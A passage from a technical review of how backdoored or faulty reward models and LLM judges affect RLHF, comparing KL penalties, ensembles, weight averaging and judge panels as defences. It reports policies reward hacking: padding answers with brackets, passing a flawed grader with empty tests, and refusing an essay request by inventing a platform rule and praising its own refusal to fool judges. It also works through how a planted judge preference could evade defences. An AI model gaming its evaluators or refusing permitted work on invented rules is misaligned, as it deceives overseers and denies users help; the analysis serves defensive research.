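The figures in brackets are the average S divided by its standard deviation across pairs. They indicate how consistent a shift was but are a poor guide to its size. At some earlier steps, rudeness did transfer to the Qwen policy that wrote words, but the effect was no longer detectable at the end.

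In two cells, the policy ended up further from the judge's disposition than its partner. The persuasive judge moved its policy in the expected direction by step 8, but the shift had reversed by step 64. In the rude cell, the policy became less likely than its partner to describe itself as rude in the main test, but at some steps it leaned towards rudeness when it had to choose between the two adjectives. An attacker could not rely on this method to produce a chosen disposition, at least in models like these.

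The paper presents the results as a safety risk because undesirable dispositions reached the policy's answers. In those answers the policy described itself, and the researchers assessed them by their probabilities. The choices implied by these probabilities moved by at most about one percentage point. The researchers did not test whether the policy became ruder to users.

### A check before training

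Kim and Choi propose measuring emission and absorption before training. A developer would collect lists or answers from the untrained policy and have the judge score them twice, first under instructions to hold a named disposition and then under instructions to hold its opposite. The developer would then calculate whether the difference in scores would move that policy. If it would, the developer could replace the judge.

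Of the twelve cells with rude, harsh and persuasive judges, the three with the weakest absorption never showed transfer, and the other nine all began to move in the predicted direction by step 8. The correlation between absorption and transfer was between 0.32 and 0.46 up to step 32 but only 0.14 at step 80, by which point absorption had lost most of its predictive value.

The check also requires the developer to know which dispositions to look for. It estimates whether a disposition would pass from this judge to this policy if the judge had it, but the developer has to find out separately whether the judge does. A backdoor would make that harder, because a preference that appears only on certain prompts would affect the measurements only if the developer happened to include those prompts. None of the judges in the study had a trigger.

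## Experiments with faulty but unpoisoned reward models

Unlike the attack studies with a separate judge, experiments on reward hacking have varied both the KL penalty and the number of judges. Nobody tampers with the reward model in these experiments, and the policy exploits errors it comes across during training.

This evidence is indirect, because an attacker can put an error in ordinary text and in several judges at once. Negative results therefore apply to backdoored judges more reliably than positive ones. A KL penalty that can't keep a policy away from accidental errors probably won't keep it away from a planted error closer to the reference model.

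### The first measurements

Most of this research follows a design from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which replaced human raters with a gold-standard reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model chose the better answer in each of many pairs. Smaller reward models learned from those choices, and policies then trained on the smaller models' scores. At any point, the gold-standard model could score a policy by the standard that the smaller models were supposed to have learned.

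The smaller reward model's score kept rising during training, while the gold-standard score rose for a time and then fell. At a given distance from the reference model, adding a KL penalty raised the policy's score from the smaller reward model but did not measurably improve its gold-standard score. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and his co-authors cautioned that this might depend on their settings. Stopping early protects against a backdoor only if the policy learns the target behaviour more slowly than it learns everything else.

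### A range of KL weights against a language-model judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same design to language-model judges. The gold-standard judge was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which reasoned at length before giving each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 9. The team used about 164,000 of its judgments to fine-tune smaller Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, and most of those that reasoned had learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning.

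The team then used GRPO for up to 1,200 steps to train three policies, built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, which made ties less common than with whole-number scores. The gold-standard judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

All the policies trained on scores from a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. With a larger training judge, the gold-standard scores fell later and usually peaked higher first, but even the largest judge did not prevent the fall.

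To test whether a KL penalty would help, the team compared β values of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 using the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge and the Llama policy. The gold-standard judge's scores showed similar reward hacking at every value. This agrees with Gao's result, but it comes from one judge and one policy, and a larger β might have worked. After GRPO's rescaling, a score one standard deviation above the group's average becomes 1, so at β = 0.1 it can offset the penalty on 10 nats of KL. In the earlier calculation, a penalty with the same ratio was far too weak to hold back a one-in-a-thousand behaviour.

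A developer could not have predicted the outcome from the judges' accuracy. The team measured how well each judge agreed with the gold-standard judge on a fixed set of answers, where 100 means perfect agreement:

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' final scores from the gold-standard judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Low |
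| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from the gold-standard judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the gold-standard judge | 89.3 | High |

Policies trained with the judge that had the best agreement failed, while those trained with the judge that had the worst agreement apparently succeeded. A fixed test set contains ordinary answers, but a policy in training soon produces answers unlike any of them. A backdoor test that used only a fixed set of answers would have the same problem.

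### How a trained policy deceived other judges

The two high-scoring rows reflect a different kind of failure. The policies' scores from the gold-standard judge rose slowly for most of the training run, then began to rise much faster somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps. The researchers read the answers to find out why.

The Llama policy trained by the 4B reasoning judge had learned to refuse. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy did not allow it to write essays. It then wrote a marker suggesting that the answer had ended, praised its own refusal, and made up a rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The gold-standard judge treated the invented rule as real and gave the refusal the top score of 9. The Llama policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 answers the team inspected.

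The judge was already instructed to look for answers written to win a high score and to treat them as very poor. Liu and colleagues also changed the format, wording and structure of the instructions and added rules against this trick, but the gold-standard judge still did not detect it.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. GPT-4.1 is a judge for Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, in this case Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy beat the baseline about 90% of the time in creative writing, which placed it above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3, both far more capable models. It scored only 39% on the benchmark's harder technical questions. Another Llama policy, trained by an 8B reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 91% in creative writing and 86% on the harder questions. This policy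 made up requirements in its answers and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own. The policies built on Qwen models did much worse on the benchmark.

The small Qwen judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 all rewarded the same useless refusals, so a panel of the three would have rewarded them too. The judges were less independent than they appear, because the Qwen judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and OpenAI made the other two. When reasoning judges learned without imitating that reasoning, the policies exploited the training judge but got low scores from the gold-standard judge. The same happened with non-reasoning judges, which had learned only the gold-standard judge's scores. Training a judge to imitate that reasoning therefore seems to have led the policies to weaknesses that the training judge shared with the gold-standard judge.

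Reward hacking was also worse with an 8B judge that imitated very short reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, than with one that averaged 200, and neither did as well as the judge that averaged about 980. Better reasoning made the training judge harder to exploit in simple ways, and the policy eventually found an exploit that also worked on stronger judges.

### Experiments in which a KL penalty helped

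A KL penalty can determine whether reinforcement learning improves a policy or makes it worse. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize posts, using a reward model of the same size. A separate language model, Qwen2.5-32B, compared the summaries with human-written ones. The policy won 25.6% of these comparisons before reinforcement learning, 40.2% after training with a KL penalty, and 7.2% after training without one. The KL divergence from the reference model was 9.2 nats with the penalty and 193 nats without it.

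The researchers then tried to make the penalty unnecessary by correcting the reward model. They repeatedly took the answer that the reward model scored highest out of up to 64 and lowered that answer's score relative to an ordinary answer, while keeping the model consistent with the original preference data. This made it pessimistic about answers that the data did not support. With the pessimistic reward model, the policy won 40.8% of comparisons without a KL penalty and 36.0% with one. The unpenalized policy performed well despite a KL of 114 nats, so a large KL does not by itself indicate reward hacking. On this task, the correction was almost no better than an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, but on a task that rewarded positive film reviews it raised the score from 91.8 to 98.3.

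Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared the KL penalty with a newer method, gradient regularization, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The newer method adds a penalty that steers training towards policies whose reward would change little if their weights changed slightly. The researchers reasoned that true quality seldom differs much between two nearly identical answers, so a sharp peak in the score is probably an error.

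For school-level mathematics problems, they used either fixed rules or a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to mark the answers. The judge saw the correct solution and rated each answer's correctness from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of test problems that the trained policies solved:

| Policy and source of reward | No penalty | KL penalty, β = 0.05 | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
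| 0.5B, fixed rules | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5B, fixed rules | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5B, language-model judge | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5B, language-model judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The last row shows the most striking benefit of a KL penalty in this literature. The 1.5B model solved 37.5% of the problems before training and almost none after training without a penalty. In runs like this, the policies learned to fill their answers with extra brackets and HTML tags, which misled the judge. With the smaller policy and the same judge, however, the KL penalty raised the score by only 3.5 points, about as much as scores varied between repeated runs. It also lowered that policy's score by 8 points when fixed rules supplied the reward. β was not tuned for these experiments, so a better value might have changed both results.

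The same researchers did tune β for a broader set of instructions, with reward models that had learned from GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences. They stopped each run early, when the policy was doing well, and GPT-4.1 Nano compared its answers with reference answers. A KL penalty raised the win rate from 12.8% to 16.9% for the smallest policy, from 21.7% to 27.6% for the middle one and from 44.2% to 52.8% for the largest. Because the unpenalized runs had also stopped early, the penalty must have done more than slow training. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since win rates with a KL penalty ranged from 25% to 39% when the researchers repeated the whole procedure for the middle policy.

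### A penalty that stopped the hacking and most of the learning

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems from LeetCode, using a grading program with a known flaw. The program accepted any solution that came with its own test function, as long as that function ran without an error, so a wrong solution with an empty test earned full marks.

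The researchers tested the trained models under four system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the user's request. One of these explicitly prohibited exploiting the tests. These are the averages over the four prompts:

| Training | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions that exploited the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| GRPO with no penalty | 44.0% | 50% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 40.3% | 0% |
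| GRPO with a KL penalty only under the default prompt | 44.2% | Under 0.1% |

The ordinary KL penalty eliminated the exploit, but also about four-fifths of the improvement in correct solutions. The exact share is uncertain because that improvement was only 4.5 points to begin with, and the standard deviation across repeated runs was above 5 points under some prompts. The calculation with the product comparisons predicted a loss of this kind.

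The last row shows the researchers' own method. They trained the policy under a system prompt describing a programmer, but measured its KL from the starting model only under the default prompt. The policy could then change a good deal on the programming task as long as its behaviour under the default prompt stayed the same. It kept the gains in accuracy and hardly ever exploited the flaw, even under the prompt used in training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the policy has to find an exploit by chance before reinforcement learning can reward it, and that the penalty makes this less likely.

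### Why the results disagree

The size of β does not explain why Liu's team saw no benefit, since by a rough measure their penalty was the strictest of the three. At their highest setting, a score one standard deviation above average could offset 10 nats of KL, compared with 20 in the programming experiment. Ackermann's mathematics experiments did not divide rewards by their standard deviation, but the difference between the judge's lowest and highest scores for correctness could offset 40 nats.

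A better explanation is that the tasks allowed different kinds of exploit. Exploiting the programming flaw required a specific piece of code, and the untrained model never did so in the tests. Strings of brackets and invented tags are also unusual text. The calculation predicts that a KL penalty works best against behaviour that the reference model almost never produces, as in these cases. A policy can probably exploit a judge of general answers more gradually, through small changes in tone, length or format that each add little to the penalty.

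The length of training probably mattered too. Liu's policies trained for up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours on 64 graphics processors. One of Ackermann's mathematics runs took less than an hour and a half on eight processors of a newer model. A penalty that mainly slows a policy down will look effective in a short run but fail in a long one.

The quality of the reward model explains some of the remaining differences. A penalty can prevent more damage when the scores are poor, and the clearest benefits came with reward models or judges of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Liu's 14-billion-parameter judge was much better, so the policy could be optimized further before its answers got worse. But the small judge in the mathematics experiments helped to ruin one policy and only held back another, so quality is at most part of the explanation.

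The studies also measured different things. Xu's and Ackermann's teams compared the quality of finished policies, while Liu's team looked for reward hacking throughout training. A policy trained with a KL penalty can exploit its judge and still end up better than one trained without it. None of these results establishes a value of β that would be safe with a different judge, task or length of training.

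### Ensembles of honest reward models

Experiments with several reward models have given more consistent results. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of reward models on the same preference data, varying only the random seed. A larger reward model served as the gold standard. Some runs used data with 25% of the preference labels wrong, to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

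The experiments compared averaging the reward models' scores with two more cautious rules, taking the minimum and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. When the reward was used to pick the best of many answers, the cautious rules almost eliminated the decline in gold-standard scores and improved performance by up to 70% over a single reward model. In PPO training, they reduced the decline but did not always eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty eliminated it without reducing performance. This is one of the few direct tests of the two safeguards together, and it suggests that a weak KL penalty can be useful when it is not the only safeguard.

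Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more cautious conclusion in *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. They found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data could score a trained policy's answers very differently. Ensembles therefore worked better than single models. They worked better still when their members had been pretrained separately, instead of starting from one pretrained model and differing only in fine-tuning. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training.

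Even those ensembles had errors that every member shared. For example, a policy trained to be helpful learned to format its answers as lists because all the reward models overvalued lists. No rule for combining scores can correct an error that appears in every one of them. The reward models had learned the pattern from their common preference data, and separate pretraining did not remove it.

An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for scoring. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by averaging the reward models' weights into a single model. The models must start from the same pretrained model, because otherwise their weights do not correspond closely enough to average. In a summarization task, a policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with one ordinary reward model. Averaging weights also reduced memorization of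 wrong labels. It preserves features that every training run learns, while the peculiarities of a single run tend to cancel out.

Disagreement within an ensemble can also point to errors before a policy exploits them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced Adv-RM, a method that trains a policy to find answers that one reward model scores highly and another does not, then adds them to the reward model's training data as examples of poor quality. The method found bad answers that even a 340-billion-parameter reward model scored highly, and correcting these errors made later policy training more stable. But the search depends on disagreement, so it cannot find an answer that all the models wrongly favour. It would have missed the lists in Eisenstein's experiments, and it might have missed the invented policies that misled both of Liu's judges.

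### What a planted error would change

The successful KL penalties still allowed enough divergence for a backdoor. Xu's penalized policy avoided the worst reward hacking but was 9.2 nats from its reference model. In the purchasing example, the planted praise required only 2.7 nats, and only on prompts with the trigger. A penalty can therefore prevent strings of brackets while having almost no effect on fluent praise.

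Some improvements on the ordinary KL penalty could help an attacker. Ackermann and colleagues found that training often improved when they replaced the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. With a 1-billion-parameter summarizer, this raised the win rate from 62% to 78%. But they also show that, if each stage reaches its best policy, k stages with the same β end at the same policy as one stage with β/k. Suppose a backdoor adds 1 to the reward for a behaviour that initially appears in one of every thousand answers. One stage at β = 0.5 raises that share to 0.7%. Five such stages raise it to 96%, the same as one stage at β = 0.1.

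Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularization may favour a wrong answer if the reward around it is flat. They did not encounter this and knew of no reward with that property, but a backdoored judge could easily have it. If the judge adds the same bonus to every reasonable way of praising a company, small changes in wording don't change the score, so there is no sharp peak for the method to avoid. Xu and colleagues' pessimistic reward model must stay consistent with its preference data, so any poisoned comparisons in that data would still support the planted preference.

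Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing a planted behaviour, although they used supervised fine-tuning rather than a judge. They taught models to respond to four kinds of backdoor trigger and penalized KL only under the default prompt. The unwanted behaviour became rarer without the trigger but stayed about as common with it. In a related experiment without a backdoor, they taught Qwen3-4B to exploit tests under one system prompt. It did so in 69% of cases under that prompt and about as often under others. With the penalty, the rate fell to 11% under other prompts and rose to 74% under the training prompt. A penalty measured only on ordinary prompts can therefore limit a backdoor more closely to its trigger and make it harder to notice. Unlike this one, an ordinary KL penalty also applies to any triggered prompts in the training data.

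Whether an ensemble helps depends on whether its members learned the same planted preference. Suppose five reward models learned it from one poisoned dataset, and each adds a bonus of 1. The average, the median and the minimum of their scores all include the full bonus, so at β = 0.1 the one-in-a-thousand behaviour again reaches a probability of 96%. A penalty for disagreement does not reduce the bonus, because the models agree on it. Coste's ensembles and Ramé's averaged models both used common preference data, so both would be vulnerable if that data were poisoned.

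The good results with 25% wrong labels offer little reassurance about poisoning. Random mistakes follow no pattern, so a reward model can learn little from them except to be less certain, whereas poisoned labels all associate the same trigger with the same behaviour. *RLHFPoison* needed to flip only 5% of labels, and every member of an ensemble could learn the pattern. Averaging the members' weights would then tend to preserve it, because all the training runs share it. A backdoor in the pretrained model could also reach every member, even if the developer had collected separate preference data for each. This doesn't settle whether averaging the weights of a backdoored judge and a clean one would remove the backdoor.

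If only one model in an ensemble has the backdoor, disagreement among the models could reveal it, but the signal may be weak. A bonus of 5 from one of ten models would add 2.25 to the variance of their scores on average, and a bonus of 1 would add 0.09. The scores of the ten unpoisoned reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* already had a variance of at least 3.

Even a large bonus adds nothing on prompts without the trigger. If 1% of prompts contained the trigger and every answer to them showed the target behaviour, the bonus of 5 would raise the average variance over all prompts by about 0.02. As with KL, the developer would do better to look at the largest values than at the average, but the bonus would stand out only if the judges' scores were otherwise close together.

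## Tests of judge panels that contain corrupted members

Testing whether a panel outvotes a corrupted member doesn't require training a policy. Researchers can corrupt some of the judges' scores, or one judge's training data, and measure how far the final score moves. These tests take much less compute than reinforcement learning and can cover many more cases. But they don't show whether a policy would learn from any remaining error, and even a small error can have a large effect once GRPO rescales it.

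### Panels that report an average

In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed the Panel of LLM Evaluators, which replaces one large judge with several smaller ones built on different models and reports their average score. In their experiments, the panel matched or outperformed a single large judge. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) examines what happens to such a panel when some of its scores are badly wrong.

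Judges fail this way even without an attacker. If a judge's output doesn't follow the required format, the software that reads it may record a zero for everything. Across 13 judges, this happened on 0.6% of the answers in one benchmark and 3.4% in another, where the smallest judge failed on 33%. Other judges give almost every answer top marks or produce numbers outside the scale.

Acharya and his co-authors assume that a judge usually gives a sound score, but with probability α gives one that could be anything. If one judge in a panel of N fails this way, and its failed scores are too high by D on average, the panel's average is too high by

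αD / N

Like a planted bonus, this error is unbounded for a panel of any size unless the developer clips each judge's scores. If scores are clipped to a scale from 0 to 4, D is at most 4, so a judge that fails 10% of the time can raise the average of a three-judge panel by at most 0.13.

That last figure would be misleading for a backdoor. On a triggered prompt, the judge gives its planted score every time, so α is 1 and the possible shift is 1.33 points.

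### The geometric median

The judges in this study scored each answer on several qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. Acharya and colleagues recommend combining these scores with the geometric median rather than taking the median of each quality separately. The geometric median treats each judge's set of scores as a point in space and finds the position with the smallest total straight-line distance to all the points.

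Suppose an answer deserves 2.5 out of 5 for both helpfulness and accuracy. One clean judge gives it 2 for both, another clean judge gives it 3 for both, and a corrupted judge gives it 0 for helpfulness and 5 for accuracy.

| Rule | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Distance from the deserved scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.18 |
| Median of each quality | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.71 |
| Geometric median | 2.21 | 2.79 | 0.41 |

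If the corrupted judge's scores moved further away in the same direction, the mean would move too, but the geometric median would not change, because it depends on an outlying point's direction and not its distance.

Like the ordinary median, the geometric median has a breakdown point of one half, which is the highest possible for any rule that moves along with the scores when they all shift by the same amount. If all the judges except a share α lie within a distance r of the deserved scores, the geometric median lies within

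r · (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

of them. This is 1.15r with one corrupted judge in three and 1.34r with two in five. The limit depends on how far apart the clean judges are, and adding judges doesn't shrink it if the corrupted share stays the same. The paper also proves that, for a given corrupted share, no rule can bring the worst-case error below a certain floor, however large the panel.

When each judge on a panel gives a single number, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median. Since a training reward is a single number, a developer would gain something from the geometric median only by having the judges score each quality separately, taking the geometric median of those scores, and combining the result into one reward.

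### Thirteen judges and their injected failures

The experiments used 13 openly available judges with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters. The judges scored answers from three benchmarks, whose reference scores came from trained annotators (HelpSteer 2), human preferences (HelpSteer 3) and GPT-4 (UltraFeedback). The researchers formed four panels of three judges each, then randomly replaced individual scores at rates from 10% to 50%. They measured root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight.

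| What replaced the judge's scores | Geometric median compared with the mean |
|---|---|
| Zero for every quality | Within 0.3 points |
| The deserved scores reversed, so that 4 becomes 0 | Within 0.3 points |
| Each quality set at random to the top or bottom of the scale | Error about 19% lower in one panel at a 30% rate |
| Extreme numbers far outside the scale | Error lower by a factor of up to about 540 |
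| The deserved scores plus moderate random noise | Slightly worse |

The 19% figure comes from HelpSteer 2 and a panel with 38 billion parameters in total. The panel's error was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. The largest judge, Mistral-Large-3, had an error of 1.55 on its own at the same rate of corruption. The comparison with Mistral favors the panel, because a single judge has no other scores to offset a replaced one. Comparing the geometric median with the mean is fairer, since both used the same three sets of scores.

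The 540-fold reduction in error overstates how well the geometric median resists corruption. On HelpSteer 2, with 40% of the scores replaced by extreme numbers, the mean's error was about 4,951 and the geometric median's was about 9.2. But scores within the benchmark's 0-to-4 scale could never produce an error as large as 9.2. At that corruption rate, two or more of the three judges are corrupted 35% of the time, and the geometric median can't handle a corrupted majority. Clipping the scores to the scale would have removed most of the error under both rules. Taking the ordinary median of each quality worked about as well against these extreme numbers, and did worse only when the corrupted scores for different qualities were at opposite ends of the scale.

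The mean did best against random noise centred on the deserved scores, as statistical theory predicts. Every rule became more accurate as this noise replaced more of the judges' own scores, so the artificial scores were apparently closer to the reference than the real ones. With no injected failures, the geometric median's error was typically about 1% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4% higher. This increase is small enough to accept if badly biased judges are a realistic danger.

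### How a backdoor differs from random failure

None of these failures had a trigger or favoured a particular kind of answer. In one way, the tests were harsher than an attack on a single judge. At a replacement rate of 30%, two or more of the three judges are corrupted on 22% of answers, whereas one backdoored judge can never outvote two reliable ones.

In other ways they were much easier. A judge that gives every answer in a group a zero makes enormous errors but does not change how GRPO ranks the answers. A backdoored judge can change the ranking with a much smaller error. Suppose it adds one point to answers that praise a company, on 1% of prompts, and the panel averages three judges whose combined error is normally 1. The backdoor would raise the overall error by less than 0.1%, even if every triggered answer contained the praise. A panel could do very well on this kind of test and still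 reward the target behaviour.

Ordinary failures can also help a backdoored judge. Suppose that, in a panel of three that gives single scores, one clean judge's output is unreadable and the software records a zero. If the backdoored judge also gives zero to an answer without the target behaviour, the median is zero, however good the answer is. If it gives a high score to an answer with the behaviour, the median is the remaining clean judge's score. The backdoored judge can therefore veto answers that lack the behaviour. It would seldom have this veto at a failure rate of 0.6%, but it could have it on a third of answers at the smallest judge's worst rate. Asking the failed judge again, or leaving the answer out of the update, would be safer than recording a zero.

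Acharya and colleagues say that the most important next step is a large test of naturally occurring failures on a downstream alignment task. A test of backdoors would also need a fixed trigger, a score bonus within the normal scale and a policy trained on the combined score.

### A judge that rewards a particular style

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BADJUDGE*, did use a deliberate trigger, which was a rare word, a writing style or a type of sentence structure. They trained judges on scored answers, some of which they had poisoned so that the judge would give a high score to any answer containing the trigger. In most of the experiments, Mistral-7B judged answers from a version of Llama 3 8B that the researchers had trained to put the trigger in every answer.

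When 1% of the judge's training examples contained the rare word, the average score for these answers rose from 1.4 to 4.6 out of 5, and 81% of them received the top score. When 10% were poisoned, the result depended heavily on how much control the attacker had over the training data. An attacker who could only insert the word into examples that already had top scores raised the average from 1.31 to 2.33. One who could also change the scores raised it to 2.96, and one who could choose which examples to poison as well raised it to 4.90.

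The judge's ordinary behaviour revealed little about the poisoning. Tong and colleagues checked how often it gave clean answers the same score as GPT-4o-mini did. In the strongest rare-word attack, agreement was 42.5% before poisoning and 45% after, a difference of two answers on the 80 test prompts. Because agreement was low to begin with, the check could also easily miss a change in the judge. A version that compared pairs of answers was easier to catch, because its agreement fell from 79% to 54%.

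These tests did not train a policy. The tested model already wrote the rare word in every answer, whereas a policy in training would almost never produce it by chance. A style trigger is a more serious concern because a policy can move towards a style gradually. Under the strongest form of the attack, the style trigger raised the average score from 1.77 to 4.00 out of 5. Training on these scores would strongly reward a policy for adopting the style, although Tong and colleagues did not test this.

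### Merging two judges' weights

The same researchers tried to repair the poisoned judge by merging it with another, which means averaging the two judges' weights instead of their scores.

Merging judges' weights can give very different results from averaging their scores. Averaging the poisoned judge's score of 4.90 with an unpoisoned judge's 1.51 would give 3.2, and averaging it with the scores of four such unpoisoned judges would still give 2.2. The merged judge scored these answers 1.62. A network's output is not proportional to its weights, so halving the changes that poisoning made to the weights can remove the backdoor almost completely or leave much of it in place, and no simple formula predicts which.

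These are the average scores for answers with the rare-word trigger, when 10% of the judge's training examples were poisoned:

| What the attacker could change | Before poisoning | After poisoning | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the examples | 1.31 | 2.33 | 2.38 |
| Text and scores | 1.35 | 2.96 | 1.60 |
| Text, scores and choice of examples | 1.51 | 4.90 | 1.62 |

Merging worked well against the two stronger attacks but did nothing against the weakest. The paper's main result, an attack success rate near zero, does not reflect this failure because it counts only top scores, which the weakest attack rarely produced even before merging. Under the weakest attack, merging also lowered agreement with GPT-4o-mini from 55% to 35%.

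Even in the last row, the merged judge scored the answers 0.11 points higher than the unpoisoned judge did. With only 80 prompts, this could be chance. If the difference is real, about one answer in nine gets an extra point, and GRPO would enlarge that difference whenever the other scores in the group were tied.

Two other defences were less effective against the strongest attack. Further training on clean examples reduced the average from 4.90 to 2.79, and showing the judge worked examples before each decision reduced it only to 4.65.

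Like Ramé's weight averaging, merging requires both judges to come from the same base model. Each merged weight is the base model's value plus the average of the two changes made in fine-tuning. Averaging would therefore leave a backdoor in the base model at full strength.

Merging would also preserve the backdoor if the second judge had learned it in the same way. Merging worked for Tong and colleagues even though they report that both of their judges were poisoned. One judge gave numerical scores and the other chose between two answers, so the poison had taught them different responses to the trigger. That difference may be why merging worked. Their own explanation is that a small weight dilutes a backdoor, but this comes from earlier research and fits best when one of the models is clean.

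### How many independent judges a panel contains

Merging needs judges with a common origin, whereas a panel that votes needs judges with different origins. Judges that make the same mistakes add less information than their number suggests. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation γ, averaging N of them reduces random error only as much as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)γ)

independent judges would. As N grows, this approaches 1/γ. With a correlation of 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 independent ones, thirteen are worth 1.9, and no number is worth more than two.

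Acharya and colleagues estimated the correlation by recording whether each judge's scores fell within a set distance of the reference scores. On two benchmarks, the average correlation between these results was 0.45 to 0.53, so a panel of three was worth about 1.5 independent judges. Accordingly, error fell sharply as the panel grew from one judge to three but hardly changed with a fourth. The 13 judges included several from the same families, such as three Gemma models and two Qwen models, so a carefully chosen panel might do better.

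The paper also reports correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between the judges' raw scores. These are weaker evidence of shared mistakes, because two perfect judges would also agree completely.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured shared mistakes more directly, by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. With four options and equally tempting wrong answers, independent models would agree a third of the time. The paper found substantially more agreement between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between models that were individually accurate. A developer who picks the most accurate judges may therefore get a panel whose members make unusually similar mistakes.

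Part of this agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are closer to the right one and better models may prefer them. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues proposed a different measure that also includes agreement on correct answers and the probabilities the models assign to the answers. Like the first measure, it corrects for accuracy, so two models don't count as similar just because both are usually right.

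Suppose three of five judges share a base model. Their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, and every other pair has a correlation of 0.3. An average of the five is equivalent to an average of only 1.7 independent judges. If all five had different base models and every correlation were 0.3, they would be equivalent to 2.3. Removing two of the three related judges from the original panel would improve its average, because the remaining three would be equivalent to 1.9.

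### Shared origins and planted errors

The same panel is more vulnerable to a backdoor planted in a base model. Suppose each base model has a 10% chance of carrying the same backdoor, independently of the others, and passes it on to every judge built from it. If the five judges are built from five different base models, the chance that at least three are backdoored is less than 1%. If three of them share a base model, the chance is 10%, the same as for a single judge, because those three form a majority regardless of the other two.

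A corrupt majority is especially damaging to a median. The following table returns to the behaviour that appears in one of every thousand reference answers, with B = 1 and β = 0.1. The clean judges give all the answers the same score, and the entries are the behaviour's share of the best policy's answers to triggered prompts:

| Backdoored judges out of five | Mean of the scores | Median of the scores |
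|---|---|---|
| One | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Two | 5% | 0.1% |
| Three | 29% | 96% |

The median gives complete protection here until a third judge is corrupted, and then it gives none. The mean gets worse gradually as more judges are corrupted. A developer who suspects that most of the judges share a weakness might reasonably prefer the mean with clipped scores, while one who is confident that the judges have separate origins would do better with the median.

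Measuring the correlation between judges' ordinary errors cannot show whether they share a backdoor. Two judges from different developers can have nearly unrelated errors and still have learned the same backdoor from a public dataset, which would not affect the correlation on prompts without the trigger. The developer has to know which base models and data each judge came from. Separate origins may also help in another way, since Kim and Choi's experiments found no detectable transfer of hidden preferences from judges of a different model family than the policy.

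### Splitting the data between judges

A developer who trains several reward models can deliberately give each one separate data. SafeNet (2022), an early example, divides data among the members of an ensemble so that poison reaches only a few of them. COBRA (Haider and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2025) takes a related approach to human feedback, basing the reward on a consensus of separately trained reward models. The consensus can outvote poisoned members only while they are a minority, so its protection depends on how the poisoned examples are distributed.

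Suppose 50 people each contribute 2% of the preference data, and one of them is malicious. If the developer shuffles the comparisons and divides them among five reward models, each model's data is about 2% poisoned. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, 0.5% was enough to corrupt a reward model, so all five might learn the backdoor. If the developer instead trains each model on all the comparisons from a different ten people, four models get no poisoned data. The fifth model's data is 10% poisoned, which probably gives it a stronger backdoor, but taking the median of the five models' scores would largely remove its influence.

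This protection depends on the attacker having only one account. If the developer assigns accounts to the five models at random, an attacker with three accounts has a 48% chance of reaching three different models. With five accounts, the chance of reaching at least three models is about 90%. Each model also learns from only a fifth of the data, which is likely to make the clean models less accurate and let the poisoned one move the median further. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a median rule that divides the raters as finely as possible, with a separate reward function for each one.

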